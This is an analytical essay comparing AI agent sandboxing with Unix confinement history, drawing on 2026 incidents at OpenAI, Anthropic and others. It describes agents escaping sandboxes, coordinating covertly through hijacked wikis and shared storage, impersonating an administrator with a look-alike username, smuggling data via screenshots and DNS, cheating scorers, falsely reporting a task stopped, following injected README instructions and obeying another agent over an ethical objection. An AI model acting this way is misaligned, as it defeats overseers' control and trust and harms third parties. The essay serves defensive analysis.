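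Ke's Quine solves some problems. When Li and colleagues told Claude Code to stop a background task, it reported success while the process kept running. With Quine, an operator can use the process number to stop the agent directly. Quine also puts the boundary in the kernel, which fits Anthropic's finding that established barriers held while Anthropic's own code failed.

However, separate processes protect each other less than Quine's design implies. Two agents under the same account can normally read each other's files. Li and colleagues confirmed that a process can also read the environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) of another process that belongs to the same user. Quine agents keep some of their notes in these variables. An administrator can separate the agents with different accounts or namespaces, but still has to configure these correctly.

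Ke hopes that separating the task from the data will make prompt injection harder, but doesn't claim this guarantees security, since both end up in the same model's input. Ke also identifies two needs that Unix processes don't meet. An agent may need a view of the system based on what is relevant to its task, not just what it has permission to use. It also needs a way to undo its actions without forgetting what it learned from them.

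Li and colleagues go further and argue that a coding agent is an operating system without the usual protections. They compared agents with 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks, and judged that 11 had carried over intact and 65 were missing. They based 84 of their judgments on documentation and design rather than on tests or published attacks. They conclude that confining the whole agent can't protect one part of it from another, and NemoClaw's results support this. In the incidents at OpenAI and in Irregular's tests, though, most of the harm crossed the outer boundary, and tighter versions of ordinary network controls would have prevented it.

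The comparison between agents and Unix processes is weakest when someone has to write the policy. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, a 2025 paper, notes that least privilege normally starts from a known application, but that "for LLMs, there is no program". Provos could limit a name server to port 53 because its job never changed, but a coding agent might fix a spelling mistake in the morning and set up a database in the afternoon. Its operator can write a new policy for each task or grant enough access for all of them, and most will choose the second because it takes less work.

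## What changes when the confined program can reason

An operator who grants broad access in advance is relying on the barriers to hold against whatever the agent tries. Many Unix administrators would say they were always in that position, because a chroot or a jail had to contain the person typing the commands as well as the program. That person could read error messages, guess how the barrier worked and try something else.

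### Human intruders

The Unix record supports this objection. Anderson's panel planned for a legitimate user who writes programs to take over the system. Freeman's students kept finding holes in his restricted shell, and Cheswick's intruder searched his jail for programs with flaws he knew. These attackers all reasoned about their confinement, so the record already shows how well barriers work against such opponents.

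Some security specialists saw the Hugging Face incident in the same way. Willison quotes Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, who believed that an open model from 2025 could have made this kind of escape with suitable tools. Ptacek thought people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes. This is an opinion, but an open model did escape from some of the containers in SandboxEscapeBench. It used only known weaknesses, whereas OpenAI's agents also found new ones.

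OpenAI partly concedes the point, writing that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever.

The objection is right about what a barrier has to withstand, but administrators also benefited from facts about intruders that had nothing to do with the barrier. Intruders were few, got tired, usually had no legitimate reason to be on the machine, and had their own motives for breaking in. An agent differs on all four points.

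### Ordinary work that looks like an attack

Cheswick could treat everything typed in his jail as hostile, because nobody had a legitimate reason to be there. But an agent is the intended user of its shell, and to repair an unfamiliar project it does much the same things as an intruder, such as listing files, reading settings, downloading software and trying another method when one fails.

Willison gives a harmless example. He asked Claude Fable 5 to test a product that runs small virtual machines. The agent was inside a Firecracker guest that couldn't run them, so it planned a temporary job on GitHub's servers, which could. It ran the tests there and collected the logs, and its plan included removing the job at the end. Willison called this a creative solution, but someone who saw only the commands might have reported that an agent had moved its work outside the sandbox and deleted the evidence.

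OpenAI has the same difficulty when it decides what to reward. It often wants agents to find hidden shortcuts, so it struggles to distinguish ingenuity from cheating. Staff who investigate alerts face it too, because some network scanning is normal in a hacking test.

Automated reviewers can approve harmful commands and block protective ones. Willison describes an attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger that got Claude Code to run malicious code it had downloaded. Rehberger said the attack worked 80% of the time, even with Claude Code's classifier reviewing commands. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier that had let the program start blocked the command to end it. Rehberger advised depending less on judging commands and instead running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access and keeping credentials away from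 them.

### Cheap attempts in parallel

An operator who runs thousands of agents can no longer rely on tedium to discourage the search for a flaw, even if each agent is unlikely to find one.

If each run independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ, which is 0.1% for a single run and about 63% for 1,000 runs. These numbers are only an illustration, because real runs aren't independent. Copies of one model may all overlook the same flaw, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. Sharing notes between runs raises that chance.

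OpenAI now advises other organizations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction or that attackers' limited attention will slow the attacks down. In iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a container specialist was surprised by how good agents already were at finding ways to combine several flaws into one attack, though not that such combinations were possible.

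There is strong evidence that agents are easier to multiply than human intruders, but much weaker evidence that a single agent searches better than a skilled person. Trail of Bits, for instance, didn't give a human team the same virtual machine for comparison.

### How a task supplies the motive

Cheswick's intruder wanted the password file from the start, whereas most of the escape attempts by OpenAI's agents seem to have come from trying to finish an assigned task. Moody (2026), writing for the news site Techdirt, objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word makes them sound human and obscures the real issues.

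OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), despite many attempts. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely as any other to come up there. The test's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible.

The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI ran them with different limits on their reasoning, some far above those in its products. Agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the message board. Over time, they also turned more often to methods they weren't allowed to use.

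These are correlations. An agent that solves its task stops, so most agents still running when the board became useful would have had unsolved tasks anyway. A longer run also gives an agent more chances to find the board, even if it is no more inclined to look. OpenAI doesn't report an experiment that replaced the unsolved tasks with solvable ones and changed nothing else.

Still, other incidents began in a similar way. The first notes in Artifactory came from agents that were missing files, and several of the models that strayed in other tests had lost their targets. If impossible tasks are a main cause, operators can predict when agents are most likely to test the barriers, which administrators could seldom do with intruders. They can check beforehand that a task is solvable and limit how long an agent works on it.

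The agents did not always stop once they had an answer. Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheats. The remaining obstacle was the check on how they had obtained the answer. Supplying solvable tasks would remove one reason to cheat, but an agent might still prefer a shortcut to honest work.

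### Redirection by text

A Unix program can copy a document without being affected by its contents, but an agent that reads the document may follow instructions in it. People can be deceived too, but Cheswick's intruder did not switch to serving AT&T's goals because of instructions in a file.

In March 2026, Willison described an attack on an agent from Snowflake, a data company. A user asked the agent to review a code repository that had instructions hidden at the bottom of its README. The agent followed them and ran the attacker's program. The harness approved the command without asking the user because the command used a program on the allowlist, and the check missed a second program inside it. Administrators of restricted shells would have recognized the faulty allowlist check, but not the agent's mistake of following instructions in a file it was reviewing. Snowflake fixed the flaw.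 Willison prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process is allowed to do, and to put the limits outside the agent.

Instructions can also come from other agents. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes an agent in the Hugging Face incident that had decided attacking the company was "clearly unethical". It reversed itself when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, though nothing about the attack itself had changed.

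Developers can't simply train agents to ignore each other, because many products depend on one agent giving work to another. OpenAI plans to train its models to resist messages that arrive through unverified channels. For this to work, the harness must mark which channels are verified, and the model must follow the marking every time.

### Shared discoveries

Human intruders have always shared what they found, but agents share it faster. Copies of one model also have the same skills and often very similar tasks, so one agent can immediately use another's notes.

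Moody describes how OpenAI's agents did this without Artifactory by taking over an old German-language wiki and using it as a message board for solving tasks. On 26 May, they began making some edits under an administrator's name. One account replaced a Latin letter in the administrator's username with a Cyrillic letter that looks almost identical.

Someone reading the wiki would have seen a familiar name that belonged to a different account. Site operators can prevent this by refusing usernames that are easy to confuse. But neither that nor closing Artifactory would have stopped the agents from exchanging messages. An agent can leave a note on any public page it can write to, so the more general remedy is to restrict where it can write.

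### What training rewards

OpenAI's models learn partly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a scorer grades the result, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the scorer checks only the result, it will reward a break-in that produces the right result.

OpenAI once asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send test inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs. It found a flaw that let it write files into the library's environment, used this to reach the original program, and submitted an exact copy. The copy earned a reward, so training strengthened this behavior. The remedy is to keep the reference program somewhere the agent can't write, and to withhold the reward when someone discovers a copy.

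After the incident, OpenAI searched the written reasoning from past training for similar behavior. Cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the models in the incident. Most of it was mild, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's history. In one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed infrastructure outside their task. Unauthorized communication between agents stayed about as common in that run, but the more serious forms rose sharply, such as sharing data that other agents weren't supposed to have.

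OpenAI thinks the communication grew out of intended training, which teaches models to divide work among themselves with an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents began using other channels when the tool was switched off. Some first left notes for themselves in shared storage. Others found the notes, inferred that they weren't alone, and started replying. Training then rewarded some of the results.

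The July rebuild of Artifactory erased the agents' notes but not what they had learned in training. According to OpenAI, the research agents that created a new message board on 8 July had trained while the earlier one existed. An intruder who learns a trick takes it to the next machine, but a trick reinforced in training can appear in every later copy of the model.

OpenAI hasn't reported on a model trained without access to the board, so nobody can say how much the earlier experience contributed. It also looked for these trends after the incident, when it knew what to search for. The models often stated their intentions, which makes the search more reliable, but the search can't find plans they never wrote down. The outside investigators couldn't check the trends because almost all their transcripts came from July.

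The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. Without that access, outsiders can describe what an agent did but can say little about how training contributed to it.

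### What defenders gain

Unlike Cheswick, who had no influence over how his intruder developed, an AI developer chooses how to train an agent, writes its instructions, can often read its reasoning, and can replay the moment when it went wrong.

Instructions seem to matter a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI compared the simple prompts it normally uses to evaluate research models with the harnesses and instructions from its products. With either ChatGPT's production setup or Codex's setup, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the simple prompts.

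OpenAI calls the Codex experiments preliminary. It gives no absolute rates for either setup, and "can drop" doesn't show how often the improvement was smaller. The result also provides little evidence about attackers who run a model with their own instructions. Still, rewriting the instructions takes little effort, and Unix administrators had no equivalent defense because they couldn't reduce break-ins by asking intruders to stay within bounds.

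Even a reliable hundredfold reduction in the chance of escape per run would not remove the need for the barrier. In the earlier illustration, it would lower the chance of an escape in 1,000 runs from 63% to about 1%, but the chance would be back to 63% after 100,000 runs. When Anthropic described its sandboxes, it said that it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It also said that better training and safeguards had made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do had grown.

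Replaying a session helps find the cause of a failure. Anthropic could add one warning at a time to Mythos 5's session and measure which ones stopped it, whereas Cheswick could only watch his intruder once. OpenAI also gave its reviewer model some of the agents' sessions from the incident. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of these sessions. OpenAI already knew about these attacks, though, so the result may not carry over to new ones.

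Developers can also withdraw a model. When OpenAI stopped using the research model, it locked the weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. It later found another version from the same family still in use and shut that down on 29 July. A developer therefore needs a complete list of copies to withdraw a model, and can't withdraw one whose weights anyone can download.

Defenders can also use models to search for flaws with little effort. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly, and is adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Cheswick's fake password file was a similar decoy. But an automated tester will miss some flaws, and defenders have to fix the ones it finds before another agent finds them.

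### Matthew Green on whether sandboxes are enough

In an essay published on 30 September 2026, Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, tries to mediate between security specialists and AI alignment researchers. Security specialists tend to think AI companies should build and manage their sandboxes properly. Alignment researchers tend to think a sufficiently intelligent agent will get around any sandbox, so developers have to make sure its goals don't lead it to try.

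Green agrees with the security specialists that the companies haven't done containment properly. At OpenAI, he argues, the product security team wasn't responsible for the research systems that agents escaped from, and nobody clearly had the authority to overrule the researchers. Problems continued into September, when OpenAI paused training its latest internal model after an agent reached a remote chatbot through DNS, which translates website names into network addresses. A DNS server is another helper that can carry messages out of a closed network. The usual remedy is to let it answer only for approved names.

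We have better evidence about whether the models or the infrastructure are to blame than Green suggests. Green concludes that we can't really tell because containment has been so poor, but Anthropic compared several models in the same simulated incidents, and OpenAI changed the setup around models taking the same test. The rate of harmful behavior changed greatly in both cases. The infrastructure determined whether the agents could reach anyone, but the models and their instructions strongly affected what the agents tried.

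Each camp has found support in the incidents. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a commentator who follows AI safety called the agents' behavior "exactly what has been predicted". But predicting the behavior correctly doesn't show that no sandbox can contain an agent. Schneier (2026), a security specialist, made a more telling comment on that question in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, where he wrote "It won't work" above an excerpt from the Trail of Bits report.

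Green next argues that even a perfect sandbox would solve only part of the problem, because a useful agent needs information from outside. He compares it to a prison with impregnable walls and an open front gate. He also quotes an anonymous engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, who says that thousands of researchers keep changing the environments where models train. Any change can break an assumption the security depended on.

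Too much passes through the gate for people to monitor, so Green expects companies to use a cheaper "warden" model to guard a more capable one. He thinks this brings back the alignment problem, because the company must now trust the warden. He points to the outside investigators' complaint that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

The traffic can be hard to read. In one example from OpenAI's report, agents had a public screenshot service turn stolen data into a picture, then extracted the data from the picture. A monitor that searched messages for the text of a password could have missed a password sent this way. A strict limit on which destinations the agents could reach would have blocked the service without any need to interpret the picture.

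That example also shows where Green's argument is too broad. Some limits can be enforced without judgment, and a monitor can judge the rest better without being smarter, as Anthropic's did once it no longer received Mythos 5's reasoning. But for an agent that has to use much of the web, fixed limits allow so much that Green's conclusion mostly holds.

Two weeks earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) were more optimistic in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They argue that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that extra money would probably do more good in control than in alignment. They also stress that control isn't solved and will have to improve along with the agents. They find some reassurance in how badly the agents hid their traces, which let people discover the problem before it caused serious harm, but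 this reassurance applies only to the incidents people have found.

Green's last argument is about agents that follow instructions from the wrong person. His example is Muse, Meta's personal agent, which runs in a container and can't see its user's stored credentials. Classifiers outside the container assess its actions, and a separate component with fixed rules makes the final decision. Green admires the design but still expects a worm to get through. One agent would receive malicious instructions in an email or a shared document, follow them, and pass them on to other people's agents, without any agent having to leave its sandbox.

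Unlike the Internet worm of 1988, Green's worm would exploit agents' willingness to follow instructions, which no software update can simply remove. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (Lemmer-Webber, 2026) had made a similar forecast in March, after attackers altered a popular coding tool so that it installed the agent OpenClaw on about 4,000 machines. Green reports that by the end of September, OpenAI's researchers had shown that models would pass on self-replicating instructions, but nobody had seen such an attack outside a test. Willison reprinted the worm passage the next day without disputing it.

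CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, proposes a defense that doesn't depend on the agent recognizing bad instructions. It describes a gym-reservation agent that could use only the permitted service but wasn't limited to one person's reservations. CoSAI would tie each action to a person, a resource and a set of conditions, and would let an agent pass on less authority than it holds but never more.

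With these limits, a worm could do less damage through each agent it infects. It could still spread through any agent that reads messages from strangers and sends its own, because the user wants the agent to do both. The operator could restrict whom the agent writes to, or ask the user to approve each message, though that risks approval fatigue.
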